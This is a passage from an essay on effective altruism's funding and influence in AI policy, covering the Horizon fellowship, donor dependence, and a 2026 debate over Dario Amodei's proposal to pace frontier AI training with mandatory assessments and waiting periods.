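The link to EA is much clearer for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. Fellows have since worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for congressional committees that write AI rules. The *Washington Examiner* article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices,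 secured influence* reports that some worked on policies that matter to effective altruists, and that many in the movement favor chip controls.

Placing a Horizon fellow in an office does not secure a vote, and a fellow who already believed in chip controls might have argued for them in another job. Fellows probably matter most when nobody else in the office understands the subject. Their influence there is close to the kind Burja wants to cap, although he has not commented on Horizon by name.

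His theory suggests that such influence is fragile because the money is borrowed power. In 2024 the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna withdrew from several causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving, and Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise. A similar decision about AI policy could end a fellowship program, but the fellows would keep their knowledge and contacts, which are owned power by Burja's definition.

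The field also depends less on one couple than it did. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay on the EA Forum, says that AI safety now has its own institutions and is displacing EA groups on some campuses. New donors are arriving as well. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be a main channel for the new AI fortunes. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, which is critical of the movement, expects the same. AI safety could therefore probably survive the loss of its first patron, but much of the replacement money would come from people who made their fortunes at an AI company, and the field would then depend on them.

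### The 2026 debate over pacing

By November 2026 Amodei wanted far more than disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," which means an industry shaping the rules to its own advantage.

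Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since a rich company can pay for assessments more easily than a new one. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. Anthropic's executives have ties to an EA-rooted funder, but this isn't simply an EA campaign, since Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

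Anthropic has limited influence in Washington. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) traces the company's disputes with the administration to Amodei's refusal to court Trump as other technology executives have. Money and expertise have helped safety advocates get state laws passed, but the advocates have not won over the White House.

Burja does not appear to have commented on the pacing plan, but his question to Aschenbrenner applies to it. Someone in government would have to judge which training runs are risky, and Burja doubts that agencies can do this well. A common rule still has an advantage over voluntary restraint, because a company that slows down alone may change very little. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that this would postpone dangerous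 capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Industrial capacity and rules also depend on each other more than either side tends to admit. A government can enforce limits on training only where it can find the computers, so Burja's industrial zone would bring more of the world's AI within reach of American law. But if he is right that export controls are helping China build its own chip industry, more AI will also end up beyond the reach of American law, and pacing will require an agreement with Beijing.
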